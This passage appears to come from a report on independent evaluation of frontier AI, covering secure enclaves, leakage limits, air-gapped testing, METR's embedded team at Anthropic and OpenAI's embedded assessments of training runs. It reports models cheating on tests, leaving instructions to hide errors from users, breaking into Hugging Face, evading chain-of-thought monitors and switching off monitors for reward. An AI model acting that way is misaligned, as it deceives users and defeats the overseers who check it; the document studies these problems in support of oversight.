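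The new trial had to deal with secret code as well as secret data. A developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, but an evaluator who cannot read that code cannot rule out a hidden instruction to copy the prompts. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive passages. A program then confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

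Google could not fully meet this standard. Rewriting the software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code remained hidden and unchecked. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud.

The trial protected the prompts better against accidental leaks than against a dishonest developer. The enclave's guarantee assumes that the computer's owner will not collude with the chip manufacturer, and here the owner was also the company under test. Accidental leaks of test questions into training data are still a real problem, and the trial made such a leak much less likely. It was a weaker test of whether a developer would trust an enclave with its weights, because the weights never left Google's cloud.

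AVERI received the model's answers in encrypted form, and its staff graded them. This is better for an evaluator than receiving only a score, because someone reading the answers might notice the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. But Google could not read the answers, so it could not check them for anything sensitive before they left. A developer may accept that for ordinary answers, but probably not for data about the model's internals.

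### Letting evaluators see inside

Both trials used black-box testing, which means sending questions to a model and collecting its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes using enclaves for deeper tests for problems that black-box testing cannot reliably detect. These problems include suppressed capabilities and dangerous knowledge that the developer has not fully removed.

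In this design, protected hardware holds the weights and runs the test. A standard interface, which the paper calls the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, lets the evaluator study signals from inside the model without seeing the weights. A controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave. The paper offers three ways to set up the system, which divide trust differently among the parties, to encourage more developers to take part. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but the interface is a design that has yet to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

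A test of a closely similar design suggests that such an interface is feasible. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran it on enclaves from the company Tinfoil, as McCann-Sayles and Verma report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) on Tinfoil's site. Evaluators can use the interface in four ways:

- They can record the model's activations.
- They can "steer" the model by changing its activations and watching how its answers change.
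- Some models send each word through only a few of their specialised parts, called experts, and evaluators can see which ones.
- They can calculate gradients for an input.

The test model was GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, spread across eight NVIDIA H200 processors. The obstacle that *Attestable Audits* described a year earlier therefore no longer applied, at least for processors in one machine. Models too large for one machine would need protected clusters, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

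Pour Demain found that the enclave made interpretability work 33% to 38% slower, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. A processor normally speeds up text generation by replaying a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The interpretability tool turns this recording off because it has to copy out activations between instructions. The main computer must then send hundreds of instructions one at a time, and the enclave encrypts each exchange.

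The full slowdown is larger than those percentages, which compare the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one. In the detailed timings, which appear to come from a different model, an ordinary run without the tool took 0.445 seconds. With the tool, it took 1.567 seconds outside the enclave and 2.168 seconds inside, nearly five times as long as the ordinary run. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost time. Even without that improvement, an evaluator could tolerate the slowdown, since most tests use far less computing than training does.

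### How much could leak through the exit

A developer will want to know how much of its model an evaluator could carry off through such an interface. The simplest limit is a count of bits. If each release may contain at most *b* bits and the evaluator gets *n* releases, then:

information released ≤ *n* × *b*

If a probe gives a *b*-bit score for each of *n* test cases, the evaluator can take at most a fraction *nb*/*S* of the model's weights out of the enclave, where *S* is the size of the weights in bits. For example, 32-bit scores for 10,000 test cases come to 40 kilobytes, or one part in 25 million of a one-terabyte model.

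Raw activations would use up such an allowance quickly. A model with 100 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces 1.6 megabytes of activations per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a 1,000-token transcript.

Activations can also reveal the weights directly. Much of a model's computation multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. Someone who records enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*, just as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. If *x* contains 8,000 numbers, 8,000 sufficiently varied pairs are enough. Each token supplies one pair, and a long article contains about 8,000 tokens. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact. An interface that released both *x* and *y* would therefore give away the weights without displaying them. The evaluator should do most of the analysis inside the enclave and release only the conclusions.

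The count holds only if all information leaves through the exit and evaluators with separate allowances do not pool their results. *TrEEStealer* (2026) shows how the first condition can fail. It reconstructs decision trees, a simple kind of machine-learning model, from two types of commercial enclave by combining a few queries with traces that the computation leaves in the processor. The attack shows that encrypted memory alone is not enough to keep a model secret, though it does not show that frontier weights would leak in the same way, because a language model is far larger and more complicated.

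A limit on bits also protects some secrets better than others. It can stop a thief from copying the weights exactly, but training an imitation takes much less data, and a few bytes are enough to reveal a model's size. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may regard even a model's size as highly sensitive.

### Placing an enclave behind an air gap

Both OpenMined trials used commercial clouds and moved material over encrypted network connections. But the enclave hardware does not need a network, so a developer could install it inside an air-gapped site. Because the air gap would already prevent remote theft of the weights, the enclave would mainly serve the evaluator, by hiding the evaluator's questions and showing which software had run.

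The developer's staff could inspect the evaluator's program and carry it across the air gap. If the evaluator wants to hide its questions from the staff, it could send them as an encrypted file. Because the staff could not inspect the questions, the approved program would treat everything in the file as plain text, never as instructions to run.

The encryption would require several crossings. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave creates a new pair of keys every time it starts and includes the public key in its signed report. The evaluator also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, which proves that the report is new. With drives in place of a network, a test would go as follows:

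1. Staff carry the random number in and start the enclave.
2. Staff carry the signed report out. The evaluator checks it and encrypts the questions with the enclave's public key.
3. Staff carry the encrypted questions in, and the enclave runs the test.
4. Staff carry the results out.

If each crossing took a working day to inspect and approve, one run would take four days, and an evaluator with 20 business days could attempt five runs. An evaluator on site could go through the same steps much faster but would have to travel, which the enclave was meant to avoid.

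Checking the signed report is the easiest part because it is just a file, which the evaluator can examine on a connected computer outside, using the manufacturer's certificates and an up-to-date list of versions with known flaws. In 2024 Microsoft and NVIDIA did the checking, but OpenMined noted that anyone could run such a service.

The evaluator still has to know which hashes to expect. The most reliable way to find out is to rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and compare the result, much as the Huawei centre tried to do. In the Google trial, outsiders could not do this for individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because private signing keys went into each one.

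A failed run would be hard to fix. The designers remove remote logins, keyboards and screens so that nobody can change the software after the check, but this also prevents anyone from looking inside to see what went wrong. The developer's staff can restart the enclave, but a restart destroys its keys, and the exchange must start over. If the program has a bug, the evaluator must fix it, and both sides must approve the new version. Rehearsing on a mock model outside the enclave would prevent many failures, but not those that appear only with the real model.

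The greatest weakness may be that the developer has physical control of the machine. *KNOX* (2026) cites TEE.fail, a 2026 paper on breaking enclaves by inserting a device into the connection between processor and memory. Behind an air gap, only people on site could carry out such an attack, and most of them would work for the developer. The weights would be at little extra risk, since the developer already owns them. But unless the evaluator trusted those people or had someone of its own watching the machine, it could not be sure that its questions stayed secret or that the certificate was true.

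### Sampling a cluster's records

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It considers an agreement on AI between rival states such as the United States and China. Cankaya expects that neither government would believe a commercial chip manufacturer could keep out the other's intelligence services, so the draft avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust.

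Network taps, which are simple devices on the cluster's cables, record the traffic. The operator keeps the full record, and the inspectors receive only signed hashes of it. Later the inspectors pick a random sample, and the operator must load those parts onto air-gapped machines within the monitored site. The operator cannot substitute an altered record because its hash would not match. Different machines there repeat the computation independently, and the inspectors receive an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The confidential data never leaves the site.

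Random samples can catch even rare violations. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work breaks the rules and the inspectors check *n* pieces, the chance that they find at least one violation is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one in every 1,000 pieces of work contains a violation, checking a sample of 5,000 would catch at least one violation about 99.3% of the time. The operator has good reason to comply if *P* × *C* > *G*, where *P* is the probability of getting caught, *C* is the loss from getting caught, and *G* is the expected gain from cheating.

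The calculation assumes that the taps capture all the work and that the inspectors can recognise a violation. Cankaya acknowledges that a computer error might cause a mismatch, and that a cheater could use this as an excuse. The draft therefore calls for testing to find the common sources of false alarms, and for physical guarding to prevent hidden connections. The draft is a proposal published to attract criticism, and no full system of this kind exists yet.

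The design could help show whether the model that evaluators saw in a reading room is the one the company uses in-house. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the company's internal work on the version the evaluators tested. If the results differed by more than normal rounding, the company had probably been using something else. The design would not measure how dangerous a model is.

### Fixed tests and exploration

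Many researchers do not know at the start what they will need to run, because they choose later tests based on earlier results. An enclave that runs only code approved in advance suits a fixed set of questions but slows exploration. If every step needed about 27 minutes of discussion, as the 2024 trial did, 20 steps would take about nine hours of meetings.

OpenMined and the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI ran a project in which an outside evaluator wanted to know whether a private training dataset contained information about particular bacteria and viruses. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, which then ran on more than 200,000 real documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary. Without an enclave, the evaluator could not verify that the program had run as agreed on the promised data.

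According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the results varied widely between search terms. A search for "subtilis", part of the name of a common soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. A search for "influenza" found 57% of the relevant documents, and only 21% of the documents it returned were relevant. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. An evaluator who could read them would probably have changed the search straight away. Without that access, the evaluator needed the data's owner to describe the pattern or release some examples.

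The interface proposed in the ICML paper could avoid much of this delay if the developer approved a set of operations instead of each test. Suppose an evaluator suspects a model is deliberately doing badly on chemistry questions. The evaluator could record activations while the model answers, train a probe to recognise the suspicious cases, steer the model away from the pattern the probe found, and see whether its scores improve. The evaluator would not need new approval for any of these steps, even though each depends on the one before.

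That works well for research that fits the available operations. Pour Demain's four operations do not include fine-tuning or browsing the training data. An evaluator with a new method would have to ask the developer to add it. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's projects up to 2025, the owner of a system could refuse any question, and they suggest that the law should sometimes overrule such refusals. A list of approved operations leaves the developer with much the same veto, though the developer uses it less often.

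Exploration also conflicts with the limit on what leaves the enclave. A researcher may look at thousands of activations before finding one worth reporting, and a remote researcher has to export all of them to see them. In an on-site reading room, the researcher could view as many as needed on a screen and export only the final result. The interface would probably work best there, with the limit applying only to what the evaluator takes away.

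Another proposal, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, puts an open-source language model inside the enclave to act as the auditor and carry out commands that both parties have agreed on. The model could read documents that the evaluator is not allowed to see and report only whether they contain a certain kind of material. This would have helped with the missed documents in the EleutherAI project. But the evaluator would have to trust the model's judgement about evidence that no outside person could examine, and a dishonest developer could plant text to mislead the model.

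Tests of AI agents raise a further problem because the model explores even when the code is fixed. The evaluator would have to put the whole practice network inside the enclave, and the model might attack the software around it. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave would stop at once if a model altered its weights or sandbox, because the hashes would no longer match. That seems optimistic because they describe the enclave as calculating the hashes when the software loads, so a later change in memory might go unnoticed unless something checked again. Someone would still have to monitor the test live and be able to see inside the enclave.

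Evaluators could explore a model on site and turn what they find into a fixed test. An enclave could then run that test on every later version without another visit, and the developer could not train the model on the questions.

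## METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR were working inside the company, on terms roughly like those of employees. Reuters reported that they have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

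Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised embedded evaluators in an essay a month earlier.

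METR's staff still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its neural network). Excluding customer data protects people who never agreed to the arrangement, but it also prevents METR from seeing how customers misuse Claude. The legal exclusion could become a loophole if lawyers ran Anthropic's incident investigations, because their findings might then be privileged.

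The exclusion of architectural details matters most for technical work. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Until then, the evaluators would struggle to do some white-box tests. To record a model's activations, for example, a tester needs to know which layers the model has and what each one outputs. Anthropic's staff could extract the activations, but the evaluators would have to trust that the staff had done it correctly. An embedded evaluator can therefore know a great deal about the company and still have less access to the model's internals than Charnock and colleagues' AL3 requires.

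METR keeps the team apart from its other staff. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

### Three tiers of access

Anthropic is developing three tiers for its outside evaluators, and so far only METR has reached the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
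| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

New partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. The first press reports placed SecureBio in tier 1. Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* notes that Anthropic then deleted that statement from its post and that Reuters corrected its story. SecureBio's formal tier is therefore unclear, although its work fits the description of tier 1.

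Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has no announced tier either. It will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. In September, Anthropic promised in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. In October, however, it described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

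### The exercises that led to it

METR had worked up to this access over about seven months. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's pilot with four developers ran at about the same time.

OpenAI then tried a similar exercise with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that it ran from 21 July to 11 August. The two groups published their summary in October. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published their findings in August.

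The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI both found new weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes. Evaluators who stay on site could check such fixes and re-examine the system when the company changes it, which is one reason to prefer an embedded team to a series of short visits.

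METR's longest assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The assessment overlapped in time with the embedded team's work, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

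| Exercise | Outside staff | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring (published March) | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| OpenAI's monitoring (July–August) | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Anthropic's research speed (August–October) | About 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 28 |
| Embedded team at Anthropic (announced October) | 6 | Continuing | 6 per week |

At full strength, the embedded team can put in as much work in five weeks as METR put into the whole research-speed assessment.

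In that assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of a public capability index, including scores for unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders with only the public product could not have studied Anthropic's unreleased models or asked the people who built them what had changed.

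### Moving the arrangement behind an air gap

Anthropic is not known to air-gap its training cluster, so its arrangement with METR tests only the human side of giving outside evaluators access. That side would transfer well to an air-gapped developer, because embedded evaluators use the company's own computers and offices. The developer would not need to open a public interface for them, and they could still work under an air gap if they were on the isolated side.

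Much of their work would not require entering the isolated site. According to Anthropic's September post, embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Only the first requires access to the cluster. A developer would probably keep meeting notes, risk reports and incident records on its ordinary office network, where evaluators could read them. They would enter the isolated site to run tests, inspect training logs and check which version of a model the staff were using.

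That last check is an advantage over the secure reading room, whose visitors could not compare hashes on the machines staff use. Cankaya's proposal for sampling a cluster's records would also be easier to run with someone trustworthy on site to choose the samples and watch the machines.

However, evaluators working in both the office and the cluster would need to carry notes between them. An evaluator might read about a suspicious training run in the office and need the details at the cluster, or find something at the cluster and want to question a researcher in the office. Taking paper notes into the cluster poses little risk, but notes coming out would need a release review, and reviewing every page would slow the work badly. The developer could reduce the delay by giving evaluators and key researchers desks on the isolated side, where they could discuss results without taking anything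 out.

An embedded team also suits an isolated site because each member has to obtain clearance only once and can then work there for months.

### One more insider

The main security risk is that each evaluator becomes an insider, and an air gap does little against insiders. Suppose everyone with a certain level of access, whether evaluator or employee, has the same small chance *p* of causing a leak in a given year. If *N* people already have that access, the company can expect *pN* leaks a year, and six evaluators add 6*p*. That raises the expected number by 2% if 300 people already have access, and by 20% if only 30 do. Six evaluators would therefore increase the risk by a larger proportion at a tightly restricted site than in an ordinary office.

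Evaluators may later assess a competitor, and AI companies worry that they could take proprietary information with them, according to Reuters. Employees can also leave for competitors, but a typical engineer sees a small part of the company, while an evaluator has a reason to look across all of it.

The evaluator's reports are another risk. After the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page account of weaknesses in its monitoring, which would help an attacker or a model trying to avoid detection. A developer should protect such a report about as carefully as the systems it describes, and keep it out of its training data.

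However, evaluators rarely need to change anything. Hurel and colleagues rated write access to a model as the riskiest type of access, and evaluators can do a lot with read-only access and disposable copies. In this respect, an evaluator can be a safer insider than a researcher who changes training code every day.

Outsiders may also try to reach the developer through the evaluator's organisation. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR and spent a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. If the embedded team keeps its work on Anthropic's hardware, a break-in at METR should not expose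 that work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already used several of the controls that an isolated site would need:

- **Company devices.** OpenAI's stricter rule, that the devices stay on the premises, is the one that would suit an air-gapped site. A laptop that travelled between the site and an evaluator's home could carry data out or malicious software in.
- **Escorts.** OpenAI accompanied its two visitors. An escort is affordable for three weeks but expensive for a permanent team, and employees may speak less freely in front of one. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.
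- **Excluded categories.** Anthropic withholds the material that the evaluators seem least likely to need or that a competitor would most want.
- **Separation and binding agreements.** The six may not share their work even with METR colleagues. This limits how many people could leak a secret and makes a leak easier to trace.
- **Gradual trust.** New partners have to show that they can keep secrets before they get more access.

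A developer could add accounts that cannot change the original weights, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and access that expires unless someone renews it. If managers can see which files an evaluator reads, they can work out what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation or remove evidence. So the security team could keep the logs and look at them only when it has reason to suspect theft.

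With these controls, six more insiders seem an acceptable risk for a company that already trusts hundreds or thousands of employees. The risk would be harder to accept at a site where only a few dozen people could reach the weights, so the developer might reasonably admit two evaluators there instead of six.

### Can six people cover a company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. He thinks the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and that whatever it misses will go unreviewed.

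The numbers support him. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025. That is 500 for each evaluator, and the company may well have grown since. Talking to each employee for half an hour would take the team more than six weeks of full-time work.

The team could instead read a random sample of the records, using the same arithmetic as Cankaya's inspectors. If each of the six read ten records a day for 20 working days, they would cover 1,200. If one record in 100 revealed a serious problem, they would almost certainly find at least one. The chance would fall to about 70% if it were one record in 1,000, and to 11% if it were one in 10,000. A small team can therefore find common failures reliably but will often miss rare ones. It will also miss anything that employees never wrote down.

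When a small outside team asks for the right records, the company's own staff may also find problems while collecting them. Anthropic's employees came across the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

Krell still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing, but says it should be judged mainly by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which seems fair. Until then, the team's positive findings deserve to be taken seriously, with less weight given to its silence on areas it did not have time to examine.

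Krell mentions rotation as an advantage of bank examiners. Rot ​ating METR's evaluators would also help, because people who share an office with Anthropic's staff for years may come to see problems as the staff do. But each evaluator who rotates out leaves knowing the company's secrets. A large, stable team with a few new members each year would probably be a better compromise than frequent replacement.

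### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Experts told Reuters that independence was a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company could pick a friendly evaluator, or an evaluator could soften its criticism to avoid losing access. Clubic reports that several critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic. They point to Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged.

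METR's record is the best reply. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the overall argument and Anthropic's use of a staff survey, which was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

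METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to say this suggests that it was not just trying to please Anthropic.

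This evidence shows that METR will criticise Anthropic's analysis and thresholds, but not what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a valuable training run. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it. Their shared origins could also lead both organisations to overlook the same problem, even if everyone were honest. Adding a second evaluator with a different background would address that better than replacing METR.

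Financial dependence is a smaller concern for METR than for Accenture. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and takes no funding from the major AI developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close, but no evaluator can be fully independent operationally while the developer controls access.

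Accenture falls further short, because Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of the work. It also has other business with Anthropic and earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem in the same announcement, saying that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

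Financial auditors also take payment from the companies they check, which is one defence of paid evaluation, but they work under professional standards, and many countries restrict the other services they may sell to the same client. Anthropic itself notes that embedded evaluation does not yet have standards for access or reporting, or a settled system of funding. Accenture's advantages are that it knows how businesses use AI and does not share METR's roots in the safety movement. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, far more than METR has raised. Accenture could reasonably run tests that others can repeat, while evaluators without commercial ties judge whether a risk is acceptable.

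### How much assurance the access can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI developers. They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's embedded team goes beyond the lowest level because it stays on site and studies the company as well as its models. It falls well short of the highest because Anthropic decides what the team can see and supplies the computers it uses to see it.

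What the access can support depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the embedded team can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous ability | Its own tests and internal test results | Little, if the test succeeds |
| A model has no hidden tendency to misbehave | Tests, internal research and talks with researchers | Architecture, and therefore some white-box tests |
| Staff follow the company's safety rules | Records, interviews and the systems themselves | Privileged material and anything nobody recorded |
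| The company is hiding nothing important | Inconsistencies between documents and what staff say | An unlimited right to search, and records the company cannot alter |

Readers outside the company get less assurance than the evaluators do. In the research-speed assessment, METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence was redacted.

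The paper also uses the idea of a "clean team" from business mergers. When two competitors plan to merge, they can let a small, separate group study both sides' confidential data without passing it to the people who set prices or design products. METR isolates its six staff in a similar way. This limits the evaluation, because the six cannot ask other colleagues for help with a confidential result or compare it with what METR has seen at another developer.

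Anthropic evidently does not think the separation is strong enough to protect its model architecture. A stricter clean team might change that. Its members could agree not to work for or assess another developer for, say, a year after leaving, and their employer could pay them during that time. METR would then need a separate team for each company, or 24 people to give each of the four developers in its pilot six evaluators. That would be expensive, but it would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the architecture, and with it one of the main obstacles to white-box testing by evaluators already inside the company.

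## Testing checkpoints during a training run

Developers train a frontier model in stages. The model first learns from a very large body of text, then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), and usually receives further training to make it safe and helpful. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), some evaluators argue that reviewing only the finished model may be too late, because the company's staff may already be using it and later training may have hidden a fault that arose earlier.

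When OpenAI staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. These precautions worked, but staff were using the model before anyone had a test for these failures. The agents that later broke into Hugging Face had first reached the internet in May, during reinforcement learning, before there was a finished model to test.

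During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch. When METR tested the model in June, it had no earlier checkpoint for comparison. If the final version had rarely left such instructions, METR could not have told whether training had removed the habit or only made it harder to see.

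OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Those tests took place before a release and mainly checked the model that customers would get. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 also give outsiders some records of the training itself.

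### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will apply interpretability tools to training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The other three assessors' work is directly relevant to testing during training.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the run's checkpoints, monitoring records and "rollouts" (full records of the model's attempts at tasks). METR chooses what to investigate within that run and how, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. OpenAI and METR also agreed provisionally on a broader assessment of the monitors but had not settled its scope.

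Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. Its team of six will spend four months on four claims. The team can see relevant code, datasets and training records and query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed models and periods.

| Claim Apollo will assess | Evidence that would bear on it | How the evidence could mislead |
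|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Scores and reasoning from training attempts; checkpoints from before and after a change | The agreed periods could miss the stretch of training that mattered |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | New tests on selected models | The model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | The monitors may have missed attempts |
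| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Chains of thought compared with the model's actions | The model may not write its reasoning down |

The claim about training depends most on records that evaluators cannot get from the finished model. Suppose a model attempts the same task thousands of times during training and switches off a monitor in a few of those attempts. If those attempts scored higher than the rest, training rewarded subversion, even if the finished model never switches off a monitor in a test. An evaluator needs the scores to find this out. The claim about detectable reasoning affects the other claims, because evaluators will rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise subversion.

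There is already some reason to doubt that claim. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some cases than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors that also watch the model's actions have a better chance of catching an attempt.

Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut the developer did not intend). They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can use some of their own tools.

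Transluce is allowed to publish results only about released models, so the public will learn nothing directly from its work on the internal-only model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, however, will receive the unredacted findings.

Much of this arrangement could work behind an air gap. OpenAI supplies Transluce with devices and a workspace on site, so the assessors need no remote connection. The assessors' own tools would have to pass an inspection before staff carried them in.

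### How behaviour changes during a run

Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI supports the idea that RL can change a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Apollo Research found that during some stretches of RL meant only to improve capabilities, o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about how their work would be graded, rewarded or overseen, across a variety of tasks. Another joint study, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites, found that as RL progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over the user's instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

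These findings show a trend in OpenAI's models, but they do not establish that every RL run has the same effect. More reasoning about grading is not in itself misbehaviour, but a model that has learned to work out what a grader rewards is harder to test. An evaluator may therefore learn things from an early checkpoint that they could no longer learn from the finished model.

Van der Weij, Schindler, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, try to measure what causes such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. They tested it on different models and RL methods. They aim to find which pressure produces a bad trait so that the developer can remove it.

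A much simpler calculation shows why the timing of tests matters. Suppose a model hides an error in 5% of its attempts, and that those attempts score 0.8 on average while honest ones score 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the ratio of dishonest to honest attempts grows by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 per round. After *k* rounds:

ratio = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 1.6^*k*

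share of dishonest attempts = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

The share is about 8% after one round, 36% after five and 85% after ten. Real training moves in much smaller steps and real scores are less regular, but a rewarded habit can still spread slowly at first and then quickly. A developer who tested only at the start and the end would see the change too late to stop it.

Catching it early takes more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many attempts at each checkpoint:

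*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

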